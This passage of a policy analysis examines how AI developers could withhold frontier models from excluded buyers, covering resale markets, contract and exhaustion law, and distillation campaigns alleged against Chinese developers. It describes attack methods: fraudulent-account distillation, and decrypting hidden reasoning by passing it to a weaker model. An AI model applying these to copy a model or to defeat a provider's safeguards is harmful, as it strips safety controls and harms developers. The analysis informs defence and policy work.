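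Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the two-trillion limit. The draft's licensing rules were not yet in force, although exporters already had to register covered technology with the ministry. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that which activities they had to register remained unsettled. The exception for public technology may have encouraged developers to publish before a final rule could stop them. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal.

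Other developers have become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking abilities before release. The draft export ban may have influenced both decisions, but Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as a warning that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, but thinks it is not doing so now.

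If Beijing refused licences for new weights, a pledge among American developers would become much stronger. Buyers turned away by those developers could still use the newest Chinese models over the internet, but Chinese developers would need enough chips to serve them all. Their supply would again have a low elasticity, more like a busy factory's. Some buyers would also be unwilling to send confidential data to a company in China.

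Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but its users would be nine months behind by June 2027 if nobody published a better open model. Amazon or Mistral, neither of which needs a licence from Beijing, would probably have released one by then.

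## Resale by customers and middlemen

A buyer that the members refuse may not want a substitute and may instead try to get a member's model through a customer or middleman. This is called diversion. One diverted account can harm a pledge more than one buyer's switch to an outside seller, because the buyer gets the model that the members are withholding rather than one that is three months behind.

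### Binding people the seller never meets

Developers start with a no-resale clause in the contract with their direct customer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' terms forbid customers to resell or pass on API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. But a developer that banned every kind of resale would lose customers like the tutoring firm, which sells a service built on A's model. It has to distinguish selling a product that uses the model from selling the model itself. A tutoring site that will answer any question on any subject is close to the boundary between the two.

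Where the developer permits resale, it relies on flow-down terms, which the customer must include in its own contracts with buyers. Suppose the tutoring firm sells a thousand logins to a distributor of school software and includes A's safety terms in the contract, as it promised. The distributor then sells a hundred of those logins to the software company that refused the audit, under a contract that omits the terms.

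A contract normally binds only the parties to it. A has no contract with the software company or the distributor, so it can't sue either of them for breach. It can't sue the tutoring firm for breach either, because the firm did what it had promised. The tutoring firm could sue the distributor, but it would be spending money to protect A's interests and would probably lose a good customer.

Contract terms can fix some of this. The distributor's contract could name A as a party entitled to enforce the safety terms, which in many legal systems would let A sue the distributor directly. Or A could make the tutoring firm responsible for everyone further down the chain. The firm would then bear the risk of misconduct by people it has never dealt with, so it would want a lower price or another supplier.

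Identity checks don't depend on anyone's promise, but they can establish only who opened an account, not who is using it. To register with Anthropic, a customer needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. In April 2026 the company also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian, who relies partly on informal conversations, describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. The ID and selfie are then genuine, but the person who provided them may never use the model.

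Audit rights let a seller inspect a customer's records or premises, but a determined customer might defeat them, as a recent hardware case shows. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people for conspiring to divert American AI technology to China. An FBI official said they had allegedly forged documents, hidden their real clients behind a pass-through company and set up fake equipment to satisfy auditors. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them. Hosted access is easier to audit in one respect, because the requests run on the developer's own machines. If a tutoring firm's account is used all night to write trading software, the developer can see that without visiting the firm.

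As a last resort, the developer can terminate a customer's account. This could ruin a firm that has built its product on one model, so the threat is probably a stronger deterrent than any right to sue. It is a much weaker deterrent for a middleman with a large pool of disposable accounts, who, according to Qian, can resume selling within hours of a ban. The contract terms therefore work best on customers with a business to lose, who were also the most likely to comply.

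### When a sale ends the seller's control

Unlike a party enforcing a contract, the owner of a patent or copyright can sue infringers who never signed an agreement. A developer that licenses weights might hope to use these rights against whoever ends up with a copy. The obstacle is exhaustion, the rule that an owner who sells an item loses the right to control its resale. This rule is why people can sell second-hand books without asking the publisher.

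The American printer company Lexmark sold some toner cartridges on condition that buyers would not reuse or resell them. Other firms collected the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. The law firm Faegre Drinker recounts that Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge had ended when Lexmark sold it, regardless of the contract's terms or where the sale took place.

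The court left open whether Lexmark could enforce the condition as a contract, though Ropes & Gray (2017) warn that enforcement may face practical limits. Lexmark would have had to pursue its customers one at a time, each over a single cartridge, while the firm that collected the cartridges had signed no contract with Lexmark.

The ruling applies to sales. SCOTUSblog explains that restrictions in a patent licence remain enforceable because the court thought a licence does not raise the same concern about restraining resale. Software companies have long preferred to license their products for much the same reason, and this can work well in the United States. Timothy Vernor bought several used copies of the design program AutoCAD from one of Autodesk's direct customers and resold them on eBay. A district court held that the resales were lawful, but the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision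 in *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc* (2010).

Under the appeal court's test, a user holds a copy as a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright owner calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use (Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Software Transfers*). Autodesk had done all three, so its customer never owned the copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor.

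European law gives less weight to whether a contract is called a licence. The American software company Oracle let customers download its programs and use them indefinitely for a single fee, and a German firm, UsedSoft, resold these licences. In July 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that Oracle could not stop the trade, according to the court's press release, *An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his ‘used’ licences* (2012). A supplier's right to control the resale of a copy is exhausted when the customer has paid a fee that reflects the copy's economic value and may use it for an unlimited period. This applies even if the first buyer agreed not to resell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Used Software Sales and Copyright Exhaustion in Europe* (2012). Otherwise, the court reasoned, suppliers could escape the rule simply by calling a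 sale a licence.

A developer could draft a weights licence with both decisions in mind. If the customer pays each year, may run the model for three years and may not transfer it, the deal looks like a licence rather than a sale under *Vernor*, and it lacks the unlimited period that mattered in *UsedSoft*. If a European customer instead makes one large payment for permanent use, it could argue that it may resell its copy to anyone, including a company the pledge excludes. The customer would have to disable its own copy first, but the developer would struggle to confirm this.

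None of these courts considered AI models. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process produces them and no person writes them. If it doesn't, exhaustion is irrelevant, but the developer also has no copyright claim against a stranger who has a copy and would have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law.

Hosted access largely avoids the problem because the customer never receives a copy. *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a post on the lawyer's blog Internet Cases, said on the day of the American ruling that rights in physical copies matter less as companies provide software through the cloud. Someone who resells access to A's model has nothing that a court could treat as property, so A only has to identify which requests to refuse.

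### The audit of unofficial services

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, studied what buyers of resold access actually get. They covered services that offer well-known models in restricted regions, use the middleman's own accounts and don't disclose how they reach the developer. They left out open intermediaries such as OpenRouter and the cloud marketplaces.

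The researchers began with papers from two 2024 research conferences. Of the 2,113 papers that came with code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those services' addresses, found more projects and services, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. In total, they found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

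The researchers tested three services, chosen for their popularity, public access and wide range of models. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model on one service). Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions to these unofficial endpoints and to the developers' own APIs, and averaged the results of three runs.

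The largest drops in score were for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, it answered 83.82 per cent correctly through Google and about 37 per cent through the unofficial services. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through those services. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and science, where one service averaged 2.6 points below the official scores and the other two 6.5 and 9.8 points below. When the researchers tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, the resold versions were less safe than the official ones in some tests and safer in others.

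The researchers checked which model each endpoint was running with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a set of chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their replies were unusually different from that model's. In a trial on the researchers' own endpoints, the tool was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model 3 per cent of the time. False alarms could therefore explain perhaps one of the eleven mismatches.

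The medical result and the identity failures are evidence of different faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, and the researchers suspect that the services were running the real model with its reasoning cut back to save money. On this evidence, Qian is probably wrong to cite the fall to 37 per cent as a sign that middlemen swap in other models.

The relevance of the identity checks also depends on the developer. Those involving DeepSeek's models provide little evidence about access to restricted American models, because DeepSeek's are Chinese and openly available.

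| Fingerprint matched | OpenAI and Google endpoints | DeepSeek endpoints | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Another model from the same developer | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A model from a different developer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 24 |

Of the 18 endpoints sold as American models, 15 appear to have delivered a model from the right American company. The other three matched small open models from China. Buyers who wanted an exact model had good reason to complain, and the wrong model could have done more serious harm to patients relying on its medical answers. But members who want to deny outsiders their models can't rely on dishonest middlemen to supply something else instead.

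Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services they found, and they don't extend the results to the other 14. They found all 17 through academic projects, so the group may not represent the wider market. Services can also change what they supply from one day to the next. A fingerprint match is evidence of which model is answering, but not proof, and a mismatch doesn't show that the operator meant to deceive. A pass doesn't prove that the model is authentic either, because a close enough imitation might fool the tool.

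### Prices and scale

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and two co-authors, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The story comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which says the building has roughly 30 tenants, a count it attributes to one occupant.

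Most published prices are for tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure and bill usage. Claude tokens in China usually sell for 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, according to Qian. The security company Okta found a site charging 85 to 95 per cent below the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 services and found still lower prices, including a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or roughly $60.

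| Source | What it priced | Price as a share of the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Claude tokens in China | 10 to 30% |
| ITPro | One site selling Claude | 5 to 15% |
| Lenhard | The ten cheapest of 49 services | 2 to 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | "GPT-5" on one service | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Gemini 2.0 Flash" on the same service | About 710% |

The last two rows show that resold access isn't always cheap. The buyer of "GPT-5" paid the full official price for what looked like a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy a buyer would lose, so buyers can't protect themselves by choosing a more expensive service.

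The size of the trade is much harder to establish. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of resellers in China, without explaining how they were counted. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a report that found 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases on top listings for Claude on the shopping site Taobao. These purchases could be large orders or a few dollars each. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and she suspects that users in China account for some of that use. All this is good evidence that the trade is open and common, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of the withheld supply gets through.

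### Why resold access can be cheaper

Smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones. A smuggler buys the goods at roughly the normal price, pays to hide and move them, and wants a reward for the risk. The premium gives a rough idea of how much trouble the restriction causes.

The price of resold access depends on what the middleman pays for it and what it costs to get around the restriction. Suppose a certain amount of usage costs $100 from the developer, and getting around the restriction adds $15, including the middleman's profit. A middleman who pays the developer in full has to charge $115, but one who gets the same usage for $2 can charge $17, far less than an ordinary customer pays.

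Middlemen get cheap usage in several ways. Some collect free trial credit, resell allowances that other customers haven't used, or exploit discounts meant for universities and companies. Others divide up subscriptions, which can be far cheaper for heavy users than paying by the token. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) also describes criminals who hijack accounts, and Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) reports the use of stolen payment cards. Nobody outside the trade seems to know how much of the supply comes from outright theft.

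A middleman can save more by secretly supplying a cheaper model, or earn more by keeping logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Another company could use these logs to train its own model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs. She could not verify whether middlemen systematically sell the logs.

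So a resale price of 10 per cent of Anthropic's mainly shows that the middleman obtained the usage very cheaply, not that the restriction costs nothing to evade. It also suggests that a good part of the trade would survive if the restriction ended. Okta found offers in English as well as Chinese, and some buyers just want a bargain. If Anthropic began selling in China at its normal price, a reseller charging a tenth of that would still find customers.

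Developers could therefore reduce resale without learning anyone's nationality or owners. If they gave away less credit and capped each subscriber's use of flat-price plans, middlemen would pay more for their supply. Buyers who could go directly to the developer would then have less reason to use a middleman, and excluded buyers would start to pay a premium, as they do for smuggled goods. Similarly, Hackaday summarises Lenhard's advice as saying that the fraud depends on free or nearly free usage, so anything that makes usage more expensive sends fraudsters looking for an easier target. Developers would also lose some of the honest customers that free credit brings in.

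Buyers also take risks that the price doesn't reflect. The middleman can read every request, the model may not be the one advertised, and the service may disappear. China's Ministry of State Security has warned users about weak encryption, model substitution and the retention of their data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. A bank or a weapons laboratory would probably care about these risks, though a student with a homework problem may not, so the restriction may be better at keeping out large, careful organisations than individuals.

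That is some comfort to members worried about foreign militaries, but much less to those worried about criminals. Somebody planning a cyberattack may need only a few good answers and may prefer to go through a middleman. The developer sees the middleman's account instead of the user's, as Qian points out, and if it closes the account, the user can move to another. The records that A, B and C require would then describe the middleman, not the user.

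### Legal remedies

Feldman and his co-authors argue that the American government already has the tools to go after resellers. The White House has said it wants to do so. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo in April 2026 on the extraction of capabilities from American models. He promised to work with AI companies to identify the activity, build defences and find ways to punish offenders, according to Michigan Public (2026). China's embassy replied that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies".

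The simplest remedies use existing law. A developer can sue an account holder for breaking the no-resale clause, and prosecutors can charge people who use stolen cards or false identities. But both require finding the defendant, and a California court judgment would be hard to enforce against an unnamed individual in Beijing.

Some middlemen are easier to reach through the courts. DT Next reports that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. Unlike the Singapore subsidiaries that OpenAI and Google knowingly serve, these companies hide who will use the account. But they have registered addresses, bank accounts and contracts, which a court can act on. Enforcement against them would probably do the most good, because one business contract can supply many more users than a personal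 subscription.

A stronger remedy would be a flow-down term with the force of law. The United States is moving towards one for the chips that run AI models. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely, which threatened Moonshot's overseas computing, requires sellers to know their customer's customer. Another chip rule adds conditions to export licences that restrict whom the chips' owner may later serve over the internet. The restricted customers include companies whose ultimate parent is based in China (Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). If A's safety terms had similar legal backing, the distributor that left them out would be answerable to the government, even though it had promised A nothing.

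These rules cover computing power, but not answers from a model that an American company runs. Extending them to model access would be difficult because a model developer has millions of accounts, while a firm that rents out hundreds of advanced chips at a time has few clients and can investigate each one. A rule that applied only to large accounts would encourage middlemen to use many small ones.

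The government could also require certificates that name the end user. Arnold & Porter (2025) advise companies that sell or resell export-controlled AI technology to consider asking for them, even when the buyer is American. Khan's network shipped centrifuge parts under false certificates of this kind. A false certificate gives prosecutors a clear lie to charge, but the requirement will not stop someone who expects never to face an American court.

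China could do far more than the United States against resellers in China. Its law already gives it grounds, because AI services there need to register and pass a security assessment. Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to enforce these rules against resellers, though larger operators run a greater risk. The security ministry's warning suggests that Beijing might eventually act for its own reasons, but an American developer can hardly plan on that.

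Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that enforcement will succeed against a trade this broad. Qian's description of the supply chain supports him, because most participants handle only one or two steps, such as supplying accounts or taking payments, and the rest of the chain survives when one of them disappears. Defenders of enforcement could reply that it can be useful without ending the trade. If it raised the middleman's price from $15 to $150, many buyers would give up or choose an open model.

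Another objection comes from the newsletter article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. The 187 papers are an example, since most of their authors work in places such as China where official access is restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using an unofficial service as misconduct in itself. Stricter identity checks also require honest customers to hand over documents and images of their faces, and they create a market for other people's documents and images. Qian warns that criminals can reuse those identities to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the original owners to deal with the consequences.

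Making customers liable for every leak would be unfair. Hackaday describes fraudsters who take over a company's customer-support chatbot and send their own traffic through it. That company is a victim of the resale, although its account is the source. A pledge could instead require customers to take reasonable precautions and report suspected resale promptly, and reserve termination for customers that knew about the resale or ignored it.

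Developers could also reduce demand for resold access. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic discounts, sponsored research access, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. These measures would suit a pledge meant to spread safety terms. They also propose that developers offer a simple way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. This would protect researchers from publishing false results, but it would also help excluded buyers identify trustworthy middlemen.

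## Copying a model through purchased access

A buyer that gets access to a restricted model, under its own name or through a middleman, can train its own model on the restricted model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the buyer then sells its model or publishes the weights, other outsiders can get much of what the members were withholding without dealing with a member or a middleman.

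Developers also routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing the same. The dispute is over companies that copy a rival's model without permission, usually through accounts opened under false names.

### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects 100,000 programming problems, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It runs the code in each answer and throws out the answers that fail. Then it trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining answers, one short piece of text at a time. When the student predicts a piece badly, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's piece a little more likely. After enough adjustments, the student writes answers like the teacher's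 to new problems.

The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. For example, a student trained only on repaired programs gets no examples of how to find the fault. American developers therefore hide this reasoning from customers or show only a summary.

A rival can also have the stronger model write practice problems, clean up existing training data or mark the student's work, according to Remler and Hayum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Marking matters in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Checking a sum is easy, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still does everything it should after a rewrite.

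Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes some limits of distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Customers see the teacher's text but not the probabilities behind it, so they can't use the more exact form of distillation that researchers described in 2015. Adding a teacher's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which take most of the computing power and which no other model can supply. A company can copy some of what a rival's model learned this way, but it needs a lot of chips to go further.

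The student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards along with its skills. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the teacher's answers were about those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning. Anthropic relies on its own research for this claim and has an interest in the result. If the claim is right, a developer can't prevent dangerous copying just by making its model refuse dangerous questions.

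### What the buyer keeps

A few weeks of access to a model can give a buyer training data that it can keep and use in every model it trains afterwards. By contrast, the milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union could cut propellers but could not make more milling machines. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

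Copying can also start soon after a model is released. Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to the new model.

But a copy loses value as newer models come out, because a student model reflects what its teacher could do when its answers were collected. Abdul Qadeer Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, by contrast, were still worth selling more than twenty years later. A company that relies on distillation needs access again each time frontier models improve, so a seller still gains something by cutting it off late.

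### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

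According to Uren, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not look odd for a programmer. The average understates how busy the accounts were while in use, because Anthropic kept banning some and new ones replaced them. At the campaign's peak, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each.

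Anthropic's September report raised the figures and named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
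| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

The report also alleges that, over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. If this account is accurate, a pledge meant to keep Claude from the Chinese military would have failed in this case without the user knowing that Claude had answered.

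OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, all intended to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It did not disclose how many attempts succeeded.

Few of the accused companies seem to have replied in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Uren's account of the Alibaba accusation includes no reply from the company. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later Anthropic statement (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation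 was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

Outsiders can't check most of the allegations, because the accusers hold the logs. Anthropic has explained that it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. OpenAI disclosed less, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that it offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement.

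Three American security agencies supported the companies in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. However, its list of the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of the two models, but the list is still a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of the details.

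### How much the copying helped

Distillation on 800,000 examples raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The examples came from DeepSeek's own strongest model, so the result shows that the method works but not how much any Chinese model has gained from an American one. CNAS also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found meaningful gains on particular tests.

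Somebody would have to train a leading Chinese model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, to measure their effect directly. CNAS explains that outside analysts have neither the original model nor the two sets of data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Everything else is inference. Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 billion to 400 billion. His own institute used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training its Olmo 3 model, so the amount was large enough to matter. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference. But he was writing in February, and at least his judgement of DeepSeek is now out of date. The totals in the September report add up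 to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, and DeepSeek's share had grown the most.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. CNAS argues that competitive, technically skilled companies would not go to this much trouble unless they gained from it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how much they gained. They might be paying for small improvements because even those win customers.

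Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles. One would expect this if they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if their developers had concentrated on the skills that sell.

The best evidence of how much distillation helps may come from ByteDance. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own decision. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 also suggests that distillation helps. Reuters attributed the delay partly to better American defences, although new limits on renting chips came at about the same time. Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers months, but nobody has shown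 how many.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement is the closest thing AI developers have to joint enforcement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, stays among member firms and covers only major risks to national security and public safety. Its category of threats includes unauthorised access to models and the people behind it, which would cover the work against distillation that Bloomberg reported in April 2026, though the text does not mention distillation.

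Such sharing is useful because a developer that hears of an attack early can block it before anyone uses it on a large scale. Some developers send a customer the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request, so the developer doesn't have to store it. In an attack that became known in the summer, researchers gave encrypted reasoning from a strong model to a weaker model from the same developer, which wrote it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After they reported the problem, the same attacks stopped working. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar trick, and OpenAI has shared with the Forum what it learned from its own case.

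A promise to refuse customers, which the agreement is not known to contain, would not help much by itself, because the distillers rarely bought access under their own names. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies when the February campaigns took place. A promise among members to maintain a minimum level of protection would probably help more. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, found that the safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic has an interest in this account too, but it also admits that one of its own models was an easier target.

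### Whether raising the cost is enough

Remler and Hayum want companies to cooperate much more. A distiller can split its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only a fragment. Amazon also promises cloud customers not to show their requests to the model's developer. Remler and Hayum propose that companies convert suspicious requests into short codes, called hashes, and store them in a shared database. Matching codes from two companies would suggest a single campaign without revealing what ordinary customers had written. They also want xAI to join the Forum, which it had not done by June, and routing services like OpenRouter to join the work on distillation. Under their proposal, the government would sanction middlemen first, then the Chinese developers themselves if they continued.

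Uren thinks measures will have a limited effect unless they shut almost everyone out. Students, professors and programmers pay for the networks that resell American models in China, and the records that distillers want are a by-product of that trade. Blocking the distillers would therefore leave the networks in business. He considers action against particular companies more promising but doubts that Washington will risk its relations with Beijing. In June the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

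The strongest evidence against Uren's view appeared after he wrote in July. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. They limit how it moves between accounts, block requests that try to extract it and charge for the blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

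If Anthropic blocks 90 per cent of a distiller's requests, the distiller has to send ten times as many to get the same number of useful answers. If Anthropic blocks 99 per cent, it has to send a hundred times as many. Blocked requests cost money too, so the bill rises by the same multiple. A distiller that buys from a middleman at 10 to 30 per cent of the official price would, after a tenfold rise, pay between one and three times what an honest customer pays for each useful answer. A large company could afford that for its most valuable data. A hundredfold rise would make reasoning copied from Claude very expensive, and many distillers would look for another source.

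This calculation may overstate the effect. Some of the reported fall may come from distillers who stopped trying, and the bill doesn't deter those who pay with stolen cards.

Some distillers do seem to have found another model to copy. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Neither company had confirmed this, and no technical evidence is public. One of the models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about two months behind the frontier when it was released. If the report is right, Anthropic's defences protected Claude but did little to slow Moonshot down.

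That supports CNAS's case for acting together. If only one developer makes its models harder to copy, distillers mostly switch to its competitors' models, whereas the same defences at every leading developer would leave them with older or weaker models to copy.

Joint defences would not stop the trade in records of conversations with a model. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from middlemen who had logged ordinary users' conversations with Claude. These conversations look normal because they come from ordinary use. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Uren is right that this problem will persist, but transcripts are worth less to a distiller when the developer has hidden the model's reasoning.

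How expensive copying must be depends on what the members want. If they are worried about cheap imitations, they need only make copying cost more than the alternatives, such as paying experts to write training data. If they want to deny outsiders a dangerous ability, a high cost may not be enough, because anyone could use a single successful copy once its weights were published. They could instead keep the most dangerous models off general sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use.

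The defences are also expensive for the seller. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Honest customers can be harmed too. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, but if it counts by request, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could still be wrongly blocked. The three security agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer caught by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it, which seems worse than a refusal the customer can appeal.

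There is also a case for leaving some copying alone, because a developer that relies on answers from American models may never build the skills and equipment to get ahead. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat that pulls them. ByteDance's founder gave much the same reason for abandoning the method. Lambert doubts that copying sets such a firm limit, because student models sometimes surpass their teachers. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus model, and he credits much of that to distillation from Opus.

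## Why a member would keep or break the pledge

Every member of a non-sale pledge gives up revenue, while sellers outside it benefit from the added safety and gain the customers that members refuse. A member can therefore be tempted to leave, secretly break the pledge or push for weaker terms. Economists have studied similar temptations in cartels and environmental treaties.

### When a group of sellers holds together

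d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price. The cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. If a cartel has k members, these conditions are:

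profit of an outsider beside k − 1 members ≤ profit of a member among k

profit of a member among k + 1 ≤ profit of an outsider beside k members

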